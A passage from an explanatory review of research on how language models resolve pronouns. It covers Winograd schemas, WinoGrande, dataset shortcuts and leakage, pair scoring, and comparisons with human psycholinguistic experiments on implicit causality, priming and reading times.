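| 2019 | RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% |

In one study people scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas, so the gap had almost closed by the end of 2019.

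WinoGrande, which helped RoBERTa reach the highest score in the table, is a set of about 44,000 schema-like sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun. Paid crowd workers wrote them for a 2020 study by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues. To remove sentences that a model could solve from superficial patterns, the researchers repeatedly trained batches of simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal vectors and discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, which left 12,282. People scored 94% on WinoGrande and RoBERTa scored 79.1%, but a larger model with more training soon reached 91.3%.

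The filter didn't remove every shortcut. In one surviving sentence, a doctor has diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. In another, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is which were square. The filter also often removed only one sentence of a pair, and Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered sentences had no partner. A rule that ignores the deciding word gets one sentence of every full pair wrong, but it can be right more than half the time on sentences without a partner.

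Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the challenge from the start, concluded that models had beaten it without acquiring reliable common sense. They blamed their own assumption that a machine must solve a task the way people do. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to beat the challenge. But a model's failures on other tasks don't show how it solved Winograd schemas, so researchers had to look for the shortcuts directly.

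### Answering by association

A column in Quanta Magazine (2021) gives the example "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", paired with a version ending in "slower". A program could get both right by using the fact that texts about sports cars often mention speed, without knowing that the faster of two vehicles does the passing. At the time, models scored about 97%, roughly human performance, on a set of schemas from SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests.

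Paul Trichelair and colleagues had people mark the sentences in WSC273 that could be solved by association, which came to 37, or 13.6%. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" either "repaired" or "removed", depending on the version. People repair roofs more often than they repair trees.

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, measured how far association alone could go. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

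$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Choosing the candidate with the higher value for the deciding words gave 54.4% accuracy on the full collection. This rule did almost as well on the associative sentences as the language models that had no training on schemas, but it did no better than guessing on the others.

Obvious associations of this kind can't account for scores near 90%. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained the WinoGrande version of RoBERTa. It scored 89.7% on the whole challenge and 89.5% without the sentences that Trichelair's annotators had marked. The annotators could have missed subtler patterns, so Elazar and colleagues also tried deleting parts of the sentences. In one version they removed both candidates from the text, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the model still had to choose between the trophy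 and the suitcase. In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". Accuracy fell to 60.7% in the first version and 64.9% in the second, well below 90% but above the 50% expected from guessing.

They treat any score above chance on these fragments as a sign of flaws in the test, because people shouldn't be able to solve them. That seems too strict for the first kind, because someone who knows that the choice is between a trophy and a suitcase can use knowledge about those objects to guess which was supposed to go into the other. Scoring above chance on the second kind is better evidence of association, since so little of the situation remains.

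### Scoring both sentences together

A program that always picks the suitcase gets 50% on the trophy schema, and it gets that credit for a sentence it has effectively ignored. *Pair scoring* gives a point only if the program answers both sentences correctly. Someone guessing at random gets 25% on average, and a program that never changes its answer gets zero. Elazar and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring the trained RoBERTa:

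| Test | Sentences right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd challenge | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| The same, candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| The same, only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande, candidates deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande, only the part with the pronoun | 53.1% | 22.3% |

Pair scores are never higher than sentence scores, so a drop by itself says little. The size of the drop is more informative. If $a$ is the share of sentences a model gets right and $b$ is the share of pairs in which it gets both wrong, the share of pairs it gets right is

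$$c = 2a - 1 + b$$

For the original challenge, $2a - 1$ is already 0.794, which equals the pair score, so $b$ must be zero. The model made 28 errors on 272 sentences, one in each of 28 of the 136 pairs. In each of those pairs, it chose the same candidate twice, failing to respond to the word that decides the answer. On WinoGrande, the figures imply 118 failed pairs, 44 of them with both answers wrong, so this pattern doesn't hold for every test.

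To find out how much of this ability came from the extra training on WinoGrande, Elazar and colleagues also tested masked-word models without that training. A sentence now read "because the trophy is too" followed by a blank, and the model had to prefer "large" to "small", then do the reverse when "the suitcase" replaced "the trophy". On WinoGrande, the best model got 58.7% of sentences and 20.8% of pairs right. The researchers describe this as random performance, but 20.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing. It might be more accurate to say that the models tended to prefer the same word whichever object the blank described.

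They argue from these results that most of the progress on schemas came from training on schemas, which can't teach all the facts that common sense requires. A training sentence about steel being harder than wood may help a model work out why a steel ball crashed through a table, but it won't teach the model anything about styrofoam. As they added training sentences, scores rose only slowly after the first couple of thousand.

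The original challenge fits this argument less well. Without any training on schemas, RoBERTa got 47.8% of those pairs right and the largest ALBERT model got 57.6%. Elazar and colleagues discount these scores because the challenge contains many exploitable patterns, but the scores were still 42.5% and 54.8% with the associative sentences removed. ALBERT also improved suddenly after 500 training examples, and Elazar and colleagues concede that the model may already have had some of the knowledge and needed training to use it.

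### Leaked sentences and reworded ones

A model may also have been trained on test items. The challenge has been online since 2011, and researchers often quote it. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.2% of the challenge's items appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and about 30% in another collection, The Pile. GPT-3's training text also contained some of them. Exposure doesn't guarantee a good score. XLNet, another model from 2019, scored only 64.6%, although its training data came partly from a web archive that included a copy of the challenge.

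One way to check for memorized wording is to change the wording and keep the answer. Abdou and colleagues rewrote the 285 sentences in seven ways, for a total of 2,330 including the originals. For example, they changed "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" to be about Lucy and Emma or about two pairs of men, or added an adverb or a relative clause. Other versions changed the tense, made the sentence passive, or replaced names and nouns with similar ones. Three people judged each sentence, and the researchers used the majority answer.

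| | Original sentences | Reworded, average | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.4% |
| XLNet | 64.6% | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | 64.3% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande | 88.4% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

Rewording the sentences lowered people's accuracy more than BERT's, but BERT's accuracy was already low. BERT changed its answer on almost a fifth of the reworded sentences, while its error rate stayed about the same. People had the most trouble with changes to sentence structure, and the passive versions make a different person the subject, which affects how people interpret pronouns in general. Changes to single words affected the untrained models most. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 53.6% when the names changed gender, although replacing Sid with Lucy doesn't change who failed to convince whom.

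BERT's errors help explain its low scores. When Abdou and colleagues hid the deciding word, BERT preferred the second candidate by 25 to 30 percentage points. It also strongly preferred some candidates whatever the deciding word was. In one schema, Alice spots her friend Jade in a crowd because "she" always has good luck, or because "she" always wears a red turban. BERT strongly favored Alice in both versions, so the first was among its most confident right answers and the second among its most confident wrong ones. More than half of the sentences at each extreme were paired in this way with a sentence at the other extreme.

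The version of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande behaved very differently. It kept its answers about as consistently as people did, and its pair scores were nearly as robust. So its training on those 40,000 sentences had taught it something other than the exact words of the challenge. People, however, resolve these pronouns without thousands of practice schemas.

Gevers and colleagues tested newer models from the Llama, Gemma, OPT and Pythia families. To check for memorization, they searched the training text of the first Llama models for the 1,267 WinoGrande sentences that researchers usually test on. Only 22 appeared, once each, mostly in academic papers that quoted them. The models did not do better on those 22 by a statistically significant margin, though the closest result ($p = 0.054$) and the small number of sentences leave room for a modest effect. None of the test sentences appeared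 in The Pile, the text Pythia was trained on.

Yet every model did worse when the researchers paraphrased the sentences so that the blank came at the end. The largest Llama 2 model's accuracy dropped from 78% to 70% on WinoGrande. On a sample of 100 sentences from the original challenge, which models had probably seen in training, its accuracy dropped from 88% to 66%. Memorization would explain the larger drop on the older test, but something else must have caused the drop on WinoGrande sentences that had not leaked into the training data.

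Gevers and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on quirks of the dataset, but acknowledge that their own method could also explain the fall in scores. For the original sentences they used partial scoring, which needs words after the blank. The paraphrases put the blank at the end, so they had to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves, which again favors common names. Some of the paraphrases were also awkward. Until someone paraphrases the sentences without moving the blank, we can't tell from the fall how much of the original score was due to shortcuts.

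### Pronouns in ordinary text

The designers of the challenge meant it for programs that could already resolve pronouns in general, so they took for granted that success on schemas would carry over to easier cases. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, turned this into a claim they could test. If system $\theta$ beats system $\phi$ on the challenge set $C$, it should also beat it on some other dataset $D$ for the same task:

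$$U(\theta, C) > U(\phi, C) \implies U(\theta, D) > U(\phi, D)$$

Here $U$ is accuracy. Systems were compared on 11 datasets, five of schema-like sentences and six drawn from existing text such as news, Wikipedia and conversations. Each question offered the right antecedent and one wrong candidate.

The claim mostly held when Llama 3.1 was compared with an older program that used hand-written rules, as Llama 3.1 was better on both schemas and ordinary text. But the claim failed when Llama 3.1 was compared with Maverick, a smaller system that had learned coreference from OntoNotes, a large collection of text in which experts have marked which expressions refer to the same thing.

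| | Winograd challenge | OntoGUM (varied genres) | PreCo (English exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Maverick | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Both combined | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

On ordinary text, Llama scores higher than it does on schemas but lower than Maverick, which had the advantage of training on the same kind of annotation. Gender, number or the flow of the text usually helps to resolve these pronouns, yet Llama missed more than a tenth of them, even though it can handle schemas like the one about the trophy and the suitcase.

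Porada and Cheung tested whether Llama was failing to use gender and number, which never matter in a schema because both candidates fit the pronoun. Giving the model the grammatical gender of each mention raised its accuracy on one dataset from 0.86 to 0.87, and giving it the number didn't help, so failing to use these features explains very little. They suggest instead that schemas suit language models unusually well. The right antecedent in a schema is also the name that would sound most natural in the pronoun's place, and language models learn to predict natural wording. In ordinary text, repeating a name may sound odd even when it is the correct antecedent.

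The combined system in the table used Maverick's answer when Maverick had linked the pronoun to a person or thing mentioned several times in the passage, and Llama's answer otherwise. The improvement on schemas and exams suggests that Maverick and Llama had different strengths.

Porada's thesis, which includes the comparison with Maverick as a chapter, examines the problem of conflicting results further. Some of the conflict arises because dataset makers define coreference differently. For example, they differ in how they treat generic expressions, such as a noun that stands for a whole kind of thing. A system can lose points on a new dataset by following the definition it learned from another one. Porada also tested whether systems' judgments of plausibility, which schemas are supposed to require, stay consistent as descriptions become more general. A system that rates "a person knits a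 sweater" as plausible should also rate "a person knits clothing" as plausible. The systems were often inconsistent, even though similar ones did well on standard tests.

### Whose score counts as human

Comparisons between people and models depend on how researchers calculate the human score. A majority vote hides individual mistakes. If three readers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time:

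$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 0.94$$

In *A German WSC dataset comparing coreference resolution by humans and machines*, Petersen and Spalek (2025) gave 100 German speakers sentences such as "Jan gave Anne candy because ___ was hungry" and asked them to fill the gap with the German for "he", "she" or "it". Ten people answered each of 100 items. The majority answer was right on 87% of the items, but individual answers were right only 72.9% of the time, and all ten people agreed on just 28 items.

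Some of these errors were reasonable. People often took "it" to refer to the whole situation, and individuals score 80% if the items where most people did so are left out. The quality of the sentences also mattered, as individuals scored 85% and the majority 100% on translations from the original challenge, compared with 61% and 74% on sentences derived from WinoGrande. The models, all older masked-word models without extra training, scored between 52% and 57%. They gave the same answer to both sentences in more than 35 of the 50 pairs, while the human majority did so in 10.

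In a Japanese comparison from the same year, people beat GPT-4o on standard Winograd questions, and both did worse as the task became more demanding. GPT-4o beat people when the researchers changed the content in ways meant to favor it, so the ranking varied even within one experiment.

### Reasoning models and the systems of 2026

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) tests whether learning to do this for mathematics, code and logic also helps with pronouns. Gautam compared six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with versions trained on the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. In three of the datasets, the models had to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and in three they had to choose which pronoun to use for someone.

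Accuracy improved on all six, by an average of 31% relative to the starting score, so a model that began at 40% would rise to about 52%. Most models still scored only just above chance on the datasets where Gautam could calculate it. Some of the improvement came from learning to follow instructions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had no earlier training in that, improved by 68%, while the 70-billion-parameter one, which did, gained much less on questions about reference. Among 116 answers that changed from wrong to right, 78% came with plausible reasoning, though some of that reasoning relied on gender stereotypes, and the written steps may not be what produced the answer. These models are small by current standards, so their scores are better evidence of the training's effect than of what the best systems can do.

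Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested much stronger systems on a different problem. The material was 174 Reddit comments containing a form of "they". Annotators had to decide whether it referred to a group, to no specific person (as in "any expert worth their salt"), or to one specific person. Hartmann compared 73 people with more than 40 combinations of model and prompt:

| Annotator | Accuracy |
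|---|---|
| Best person | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 with web search | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.6% |
| GPT-5, looking up context when needed | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with web search | 91.7% |
| Majority vote of 48 people with a language background | 86.2% |
| Average of the 20 best-performing people from that group | 78.5% |

Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, outperformed every person except one. That person saw only about a quarter of the comments, so a single extra mistake would have lowered their score by two percentage points. But those comments may have been unusually hard, since the best model on the same subset scored 89.9%.

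Many of the people were crowd workers who had about an hour to learn and apply an unfamiliar scheme. Some disregarded its instruction to count "everyone" as plural, although not counting this as an error would raise the average by only about one point. The task is also easier than a Winograd schema in one respect, since a model can label "they" as plural if it recognizes that the word refers to a group, even if it can't tell which group. The results show that current models can outperform most human annotators at a judgment about reference in real, informal text, but not how often the same models would pick the right antecedent when two are available.

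Context caused the models unexpected trouble. In some comments, "they" makes sense only with the rest of the Reddit thread, so Hartmann gave GPT-5 the option to open it. Without instructions to limit lookups, GPT-5 opened the thread for 106 comments, only 28 of which needed it. It was right on 84% of those 106 comments and 94% of the rest. The comments it looked up may have been harder, but GPT-5 also did better on the comments that needed context in a run where it couldn't open the threads.

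## Human experiments repeated on language models

Many sentences in the human experiments have no right answer. After "John passed the comic to Bill. He ...", people split about evenly between reading "He" as John and as Bill. The experiments measured these preferences, and researchers have since given the same or similar sentences to language models to see whether the models have the same preferences. Accuracy tests can't show this, because two systems with the same score on Winograd schemas may still favor different readings when a pronoun could refer to either person.

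Most of these comparisons use implicit causality, since psychologists have published scores for hundreds of verbs. Most also give the model an opening that names a man and a woman, such as "John praised Mary because", and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. This shows which person the model predicts the text will mention next, but not how it would interpret an ambiguous pronoun.

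### Implicit causality in early models

Upadhye and colleagues made the first such comparison in 2020, using the probability of the next pronoun. After "because", their models gave the subject's pronoun a lower probability with verbs like "admire", which make the object seem responsible, than with verbs like "frighten", as people do. But changing "because" to "and as a result" or to a full stop didn't clearly shift the models' preferences the way it shifts people's. *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-2's biases in that experiment as much weaker than the human ones, or even reversed.

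Yova Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested six models on 305 verbs in sentences like *John praised Mary because he...*, comparing each model's preference for "he" or "she". They then measured how closely each model's ranking of the verbs matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. BERT scored 0.58 and the larger RoBERTa 0.67, but the next-word models GPT and GPT-2 scored only 0.22. ELECTRA, which is trained to detect replaced words, scored highest at 0.72. However, the researchers had to test it differently, by inserting each pronoun and measuring how genuine the model rated the sentence, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others.

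BERT and GPT-2 favored the object after almost every verb, whereas people favored the subject for about half of them. The object is the last person mentioned before the pronoun, so the models could be favoring either recent words or grammatical objects, which are hard to separate in English because of its word order. When the researchers subtracted each model's average preference, the correlation between GPT-2's preferences and people's rose from 0.22 to 0.38. The verb had been affecting GPT-2's predictions, but the model's stronger preference for the object had partly hidden the effect.

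GPT's internal vectors for the verbs also seemed to hold more information about the bias than its pronoun predictions showed. A simple regression on the vectors estimated the human scores with a correlation of 0.67, while the predictions reached only 0.22.

In *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020), Forrest Davis and Marten van Schijndel tested whether the bias affected anything besides pronouns. In "Anna scolded the assistant of the chef who ...", "who" could refer to the assistant or the chef. People who have just read "scolded" expect a reason for the scolding, so they are more likely to connect "who" with the assistant, the person Anna scolded. The verb influenced the transformers' choice of pronoun but not their choice between two such nouns. This suggests that the models had learned which pronouns tend to follow which verbs, but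 not the more general pattern that a reason often follows verbs like "scolded".

*Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2022) examined the reasons GPT-2 gives as well as the pronouns it expects. The researchers measured *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is higher for less expected words. Surprisal was generally lower for the pronoun that fitted the verb's bias, but GPT-2 did no better than chance when the verb favored the subject and the subject was female. The researchers then had GPT-2 finish 1,000 sentences and asked people whether each reason was reasonable. Only 32% got an average rating of "somewhat agree" or better, even after the researchers had removed repetitions and replaced offensive output. In one of the worst, a woman surprised a man because he was wearing a black suit and tie, which would make sense if he had surprised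 her. GPT-2 matched the human pronoun bias better for common verbs, but it didn't give better reasons for them.

### A bias hidden in Spanish and Italian models

People show an implicit causality bias in many languages, so a model trained on enough text in any of them might be expected to learn it. *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (Davis and van Schijndel, 2021) tested masked-word models of English, Chinese, Spanish and Italian. It used sentences like "the man admired the woman because ___ was there" and recorded the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the gap. The English and Chinese models showed the bias for both kinds of verb, but the Spanish and Italian models showed little or none.

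Spanish and Italian speakers usually leave out subject pronouns because the verb ending indicates who is meant. A model of Italian is therefore likely to give every pronoun a low probability in this position, whatever the verb. Davis and van Schijndel tested whether this was hiding the bias by inserting the missing pronouns into about 4,000 ordinary sentences in each language and briefly training the models on them. None of the sentences contained the verbs from the test. Afterwards, all three Italian models showed a larger effect of the verb. Further training on the unaltered sentences did not produce this increase.

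The table gives average probabilities for some of the models.

| Model | Object's pronoun after "admire" verbs | Subject's pronoun after "admire" verbs | Object's pronoun after "frighten" verbs | Subject's pronoun after "frighten" verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Chinese BERT | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Italian BERT | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Italian BERT, retrained with pronouns | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

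The retraining roughly tripled the probability of all the pronouns. To see whether it also changed which person the model favored, we can rescale each pair to add up to one, as Upadhye and colleagues did. Before the retraining, Italian BERT gave the object a share of

$$\frac{0.21}{0.21 + 0.09} = 0.70$$

after "admire" verbs and 0.63 after "frighten" verbs. After it, the shares were 0.71 and 0.64. So the verb made a difference of about seven percentage points both times. These are rough figures, since they come from averages, but they support the conclusion that the bias was there from the start. They also suggest that comparing the two pronouns with each other would have revealed it without any retraining. The same calculation gives a difference of 18 points for English BERT, so the habit of dropping pronouns doesn't explain why this Italian model's bias was so much weaker.

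The evidence for Spanish is less clear. One model, RuPERTa, showed no bias before or after retraining. Davis and van Schijndel report that a preference for the subject emerged in the other model, BETO, after "frighten" verbs, but the averages they list show the opposite pattern (0.13 after "frighten" verbs and 0.16 after "admire" verbs).

They also tried the reverse, deleting subject pronouns from English and Chinese sentences and training the models on the result. The verb's effect shrank in both languages. A model can therefore have learned a preference that its raw probabilities don't show, because another habit of the language, such as dropping subject pronouns, hides it.

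### When the stated reason contradicts the verb

A preference learned from verbs can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In a second experiment, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues added a reason that settles who the pronoun refers to. In "John criticised Mary because ___ was fed up", the verb favors Mary as the cause, but John is the one who was fed up. For 99 verbs, they wrote reasons that agreed with the verb's preference and reasons that went against it, and they varied the names 200 times. The masked-word models and ELECTRA made more errors when the reason went against the verb. The two next-word models, which had shown little bias in the first experiment, were affected much less.

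This error resembles the delay that Caramazza and colleagues found in people reading sentences of the same kind. In both cases, the verb raises an expectation that conflicts with the meaning of the whole sentence. People usually overcome it with a little more time. The models in this experiment couldn't take more time, because they pass every sentence through the same fixed number of layers. If the verb's influence is still stronger than that of the stated reason at the last layer, the model gives the wrong answer.

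The comparison with people is inexact because the human experiment used only sentences on which almost everyone agreed, while Kementchedjhieva and colleagues had to write many new ones. Natural reasons that go against a verb's bias are harder to think of, so some of the models' errors may have come from weaker reasons. But poor sentences alone would be unlikely to mislead mainly the models with the strongest bias. Those models' preferences were closer to people's, which made them less accurate when the preference favored the wrong answer.

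### Stronger biases in chatbots

The first results from chatbots looked very different. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), Cai, Duan and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, to complete sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because" and "Gary feared Anna because". They counted which person the first pronoun referred to, which is again a measure of next mention. ChatGPT's pronoun referred to the object 95% of the time after verbs like "fear" and never after verbs like "scare". Vicuna's figures were 89% and 1%. The pattern held when the researchers left out sentences the models might have seen in psychology papers.

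Kankowski and colleagues point out that the bias was even stronger than in people. They ran a more demanding set of experiments in German on ten models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, none of which had received the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. They had each model write 6,080 continuations and recorded which person each continuation mentioned first, as in an earlier experiment with 52 people.

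After "because", people mentioned the subject 77.9 percentage points more often with one type of verb than with the other. Only one of the ten models, the largest version of German BLOOM, showed a reliable difference, of 30.4 points. After "and so", nine of the ten distinguished between the types of verb. When the prompt is "Mary fascinated Peter and so", people tend to mention Peter next, and the models did too, 80% to 95% of the time. However, most of the models favored the object in general, so they could have chosen Peter without using the verb. A more informative case is "Mary admired Peter and so", after which people mentioned Mary, the subject, 77.9% of the time. Only two models mentioned her more than 60% of the time.

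Kankowski and colleagues also tested how often the models gave a reason when the prompt did not contain "because". When a prompt ended with a comma, as in "Mary fascinated Peter,", about 80% of people's continuations were explanations, compared with at most 37.5% of any model's usable continuations. Most models more often produced continuations about when the event happened. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers discarded between 40% and 77% of each model's output, mainly because it contained relative clauses or lacked a connecting word. But the results fit the earlier evidence that a model can favor the right pronoun after "because" without a general tendency to continue such sentences with a reason.

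Another test was whether the models referred to a person by pronoun or by name. Like people, all the models used more pronouns for subjects than for objects. They didn't use more pronouns for the person the verb made more likely to be mentioned next. Kankowski and colleagues treat this as a failure to match people, because newer experiments have found a small effect of this kind when people refer to the object of a verb. Fukumura and van Gompel found almost no such effect in people, and by that standard the models behaved as people do.

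It isn't clear why ChatGPT showed such a strong bias when these models showed so little. Kankowski and colleagues suggest the cause could be ChatGPT's size, its training to follow instructions or, less likely, the difference between English and German. Size alone seems unlikely to explain it, since Vicuna has only 13 billion parameters and its bias was nearly as strong.

### From next mention to interpretation

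Lam and colleagues are among the few who have repeated both halves of the human experiment on newer models. Their sentences used 271 verbs and always involved two people of the same gender. To test next mention, they gave the model a sentence like "John infuriated Bill" and asked who would be mentioned next. To test interpretation, they added "He" after the sentence and asked who it referred to. They tried four ways of asking on each of four models (Llama in two sizes, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o).

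The closest match to people came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama when the researchers asked it a yes/no question about the subject. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| | People | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the verb on next mention | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Effect of the verb on interpretation | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| Extra preference for the subject once "He" appears, "infuriate" verbs | 16.8 | 20.8 |
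| Extra preference for the subject once "He" appears, "praise" verbs | 35.2 | 31.0 |

The pronoun shifted this model's interpretation towards the subject about as much as it shifts people's. Bayes' rule would predict this if the model took into account that writers prefer pronouns for subjects. The verb affected the model less than half as much as it affects people. Lam and colleagues warn against generalizing from the match on the pronoun's effect, because it was the only such match among the 16 combinations of model and question. When the smaller Llama had to choose between the subject and the object, the verb's effect on next mention was the opposite of its effect on people. The models' results were least human-like overall when they were asked for a continuation, which was the task people had done.

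These weak effects seem hard to reconcile with the near-total bias that Cai and colleagues found in ChatGPT. One difference is that Cai's sentences ended in "because", while Lam's ended in a full stop. People often give a reason even after a full stop. If chatbots do so less often, as Kankowski's German models did, the verb's bias would affect their responses less.

### Adapting to earlier stories

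Some psychologists think that people learn pronoun preferences from the patterns they encounter. Johnson and Arnold (2022) found that after hearing stories in which the pronoun always referred to the object, participants were more likely to choose the object when interpreting an ambiguous pronoun. *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this effect, known as *priming*, also occurs in language models.

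The researchers gave the models stories such as "Ada talked with Eva. She ...", followed by yes/no questions. In place of human participants, they used 24 runs with different amounts of randomness in the output. In the first 20 stories, the two characters differed in gender, so the pronoun was clear. It always referred to the subject in some runs and always to the other character in the rest. In 12 of the later stories, the characters had the same gender, so the model had to choose between them. Each prompt included all the earlier stories and the model's answers to them. Unlike the he-or-she probabilities, these answers concern how the model interprets an ambiguous pronoun.

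One of the two models, FLAN-UL2, couldn't do the task. It got only 57% of simple comprehension questions right and answered "yes" to every question about an ambiguous pronoun. The other, InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, got all the comprehension questions right. It also adapted, choosing the subject less often after stories in which the pronoun referred to the other character. It couldn't have done this by repeating its most common answer, because half the questions asked about the subject and half about the other character.

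In another experiment, the pronoun always referred to the person who gave something, or always to the person who received it. People adapted to these patterns, but InstructGPT kept its general preference for the receiver. Lam and colleagues conclude that it is sensitive to patterns of syntax in the preceding text, but less sensitive to patterns of meaning.

The first pattern may not have required syntax, since the subject was always the first name in the sentence. A rule such as "choose the second name" would fit every story in which the pronoun referred to the other person. A rule based on name order would not work for givers and receivers, because the receiver comes first in "Ada received a letter from Eva" and second in "Ada sent a letter to Eva". The model would have to infer from the verb who received the letter.

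### Longer texts and reading times

Nearly all of these experiments use one or two sentences. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) used longer passages from three published reading experiments, in which 15 or more sentences could separate an expression from its antecedent. Most of the expressions were descriptions rather than pronouns. In one passage, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, drives home for a tool and later regrets having kicked "the metal furniture", a phrase the reader can understand only by remembering the chair.

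They tested GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-24B, all open models and all well behind the best systems of 2026. As a counterpart to reading time, they measured the surprisal of the phrase,

$$S(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding text})$$

averaged over its tokens. If a model gives a token a probability of 1/8, its surprisal is 3, and at 1/16 it is 4. Other researchers have found that people tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly. As a counterpart to human accuracy, each model answered a question such as which piece of metal furniture the mechanic had kicked, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers.

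Each experiment varied two factors that affect people, giving four versions of every passage. The first used 16 passages by Edward O'Brien (1987). The passage's title either drew attention to the antecedent or didn't, and the antecedent came an average of 5.6 or 15.2 sentences before the phrase. The other two experiments each used 19 passages from a 2019 study by Varma and Janssen. The second varied how far the character went between the antecedent and the phrase, and for how long, while keeping the number of sentences about the same. For instance, the mechanic's drive took either 10 minutes or two hours. The third varied how typical the objects were. The antecedent was either a typical piece of furniture, such as a chair, or a less typical one, such as a stool. The passage also mentioned another object that could compete with it in memory, either a typical one, such as a desk, or a less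 typical one, such as a shelf.

People should find one of the four versions easiest, one hardest and the other two in between. The table lists the models that reproduced this order.

| What varied | Surprisal in the human order | Accuracy in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| Title and number of sentences | GPT-2-XL, Llama, Pythia, Mistral-7B | GPT-2-XL |
| Distance in space and elapsed time | Llama, Mistral-7B | GPT-2-XL |
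| Typical antecedent and competing object | None | Llama |

Zhang and colleagues ran no significance tests because there were so few passages, but a rough check is possible. Four versions can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of these put the easiest version first and the hardest last, so a model would match the pattern by chance one time in 12. Among five models, we would expect about 0.4 matches by chance. For surprisal, the four matches in the first experiment are far more than that, the two in the second are suggestive, and the absence of any in the third is consistent with chance. The single matches for accuracy are weak evidence. The models also aren't fully independent, since they processed the same passages and learned from similar text.

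The effects of the title and of distance in the text on surprisal look broadly human-like. The results show little about how large these effects are, because Zhang and colleagues rescaled the four values for each passage to run from 0 to 1. Values of 5, 6, 7 and 9 would become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and so would values of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.04, although the differences between them are 100 times smaller.

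Sensitivity to distance in the text doesn't require a situation model, because a word is generally more predictable if related words appeared recently. In the second experiment, a drive of two hours takes up no more text than one of 10 minutes, so a model that gives the furniture a lower probability after the longer drive may be keeping track of time in the story. However, only two models showed the full pattern, and the different words for times and places could have affected the probabilities directly.

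The questions were a poor measure for some models. In the first experiment, Llama and Mistral-24B answered nearly all of them correctly, so an easier version could hardly raise their accuracy. In the third, Llama was the only model whose accuracy ranked the versions in the same order as human accuracy, but its accuracy was low in every version.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models lack the kind of competition between similar memories that makes people confuse a chair with a desk. Surprisal may be the wrong measure of this competition. Mentioning a desk as well as a chair makes it harder for people to work out which object "the metal furniture" means, but it also makes the word "furniture" more predictable. A model could therefore have lower surprisal at the phrase and still be less certain which object the phrase refers to.

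## Whether models notice that a pronoun is ambiguous

In "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney", "she" could be either Abby or Brittney. If "hugged" replaces "upset", most people take "she" to be Abby, probably because Brittney would already know if she had hugged Courtney, but might not know that she had upset her. Both sentences name the same people in the same order and grammatical roles.

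Unlike Winograd schemas, pairs like this can test whether a system notices ambiguity, because one of the sentences has no right answer. A rule that picks the subject picks Abby both times. A system that represents the situation should name someone less often or less firmly for the first sentence, since nothing in it settles the question. But that pattern isn't proof, because a program that only weighs surface cues would also answer less firmly if the cues happened to balance. And a system that had detected the ambiguity might still guess, since the question "Who upset Courtney?" implies that there is an answer. The useful evidence is how much a system's answers change between the two sentences.

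### Sentences with and without an answer

*AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) uses templates to generate about 96,000 sentences of this kind, drawing on the experiments by Caramazza, Rohde and Kehler, among others.

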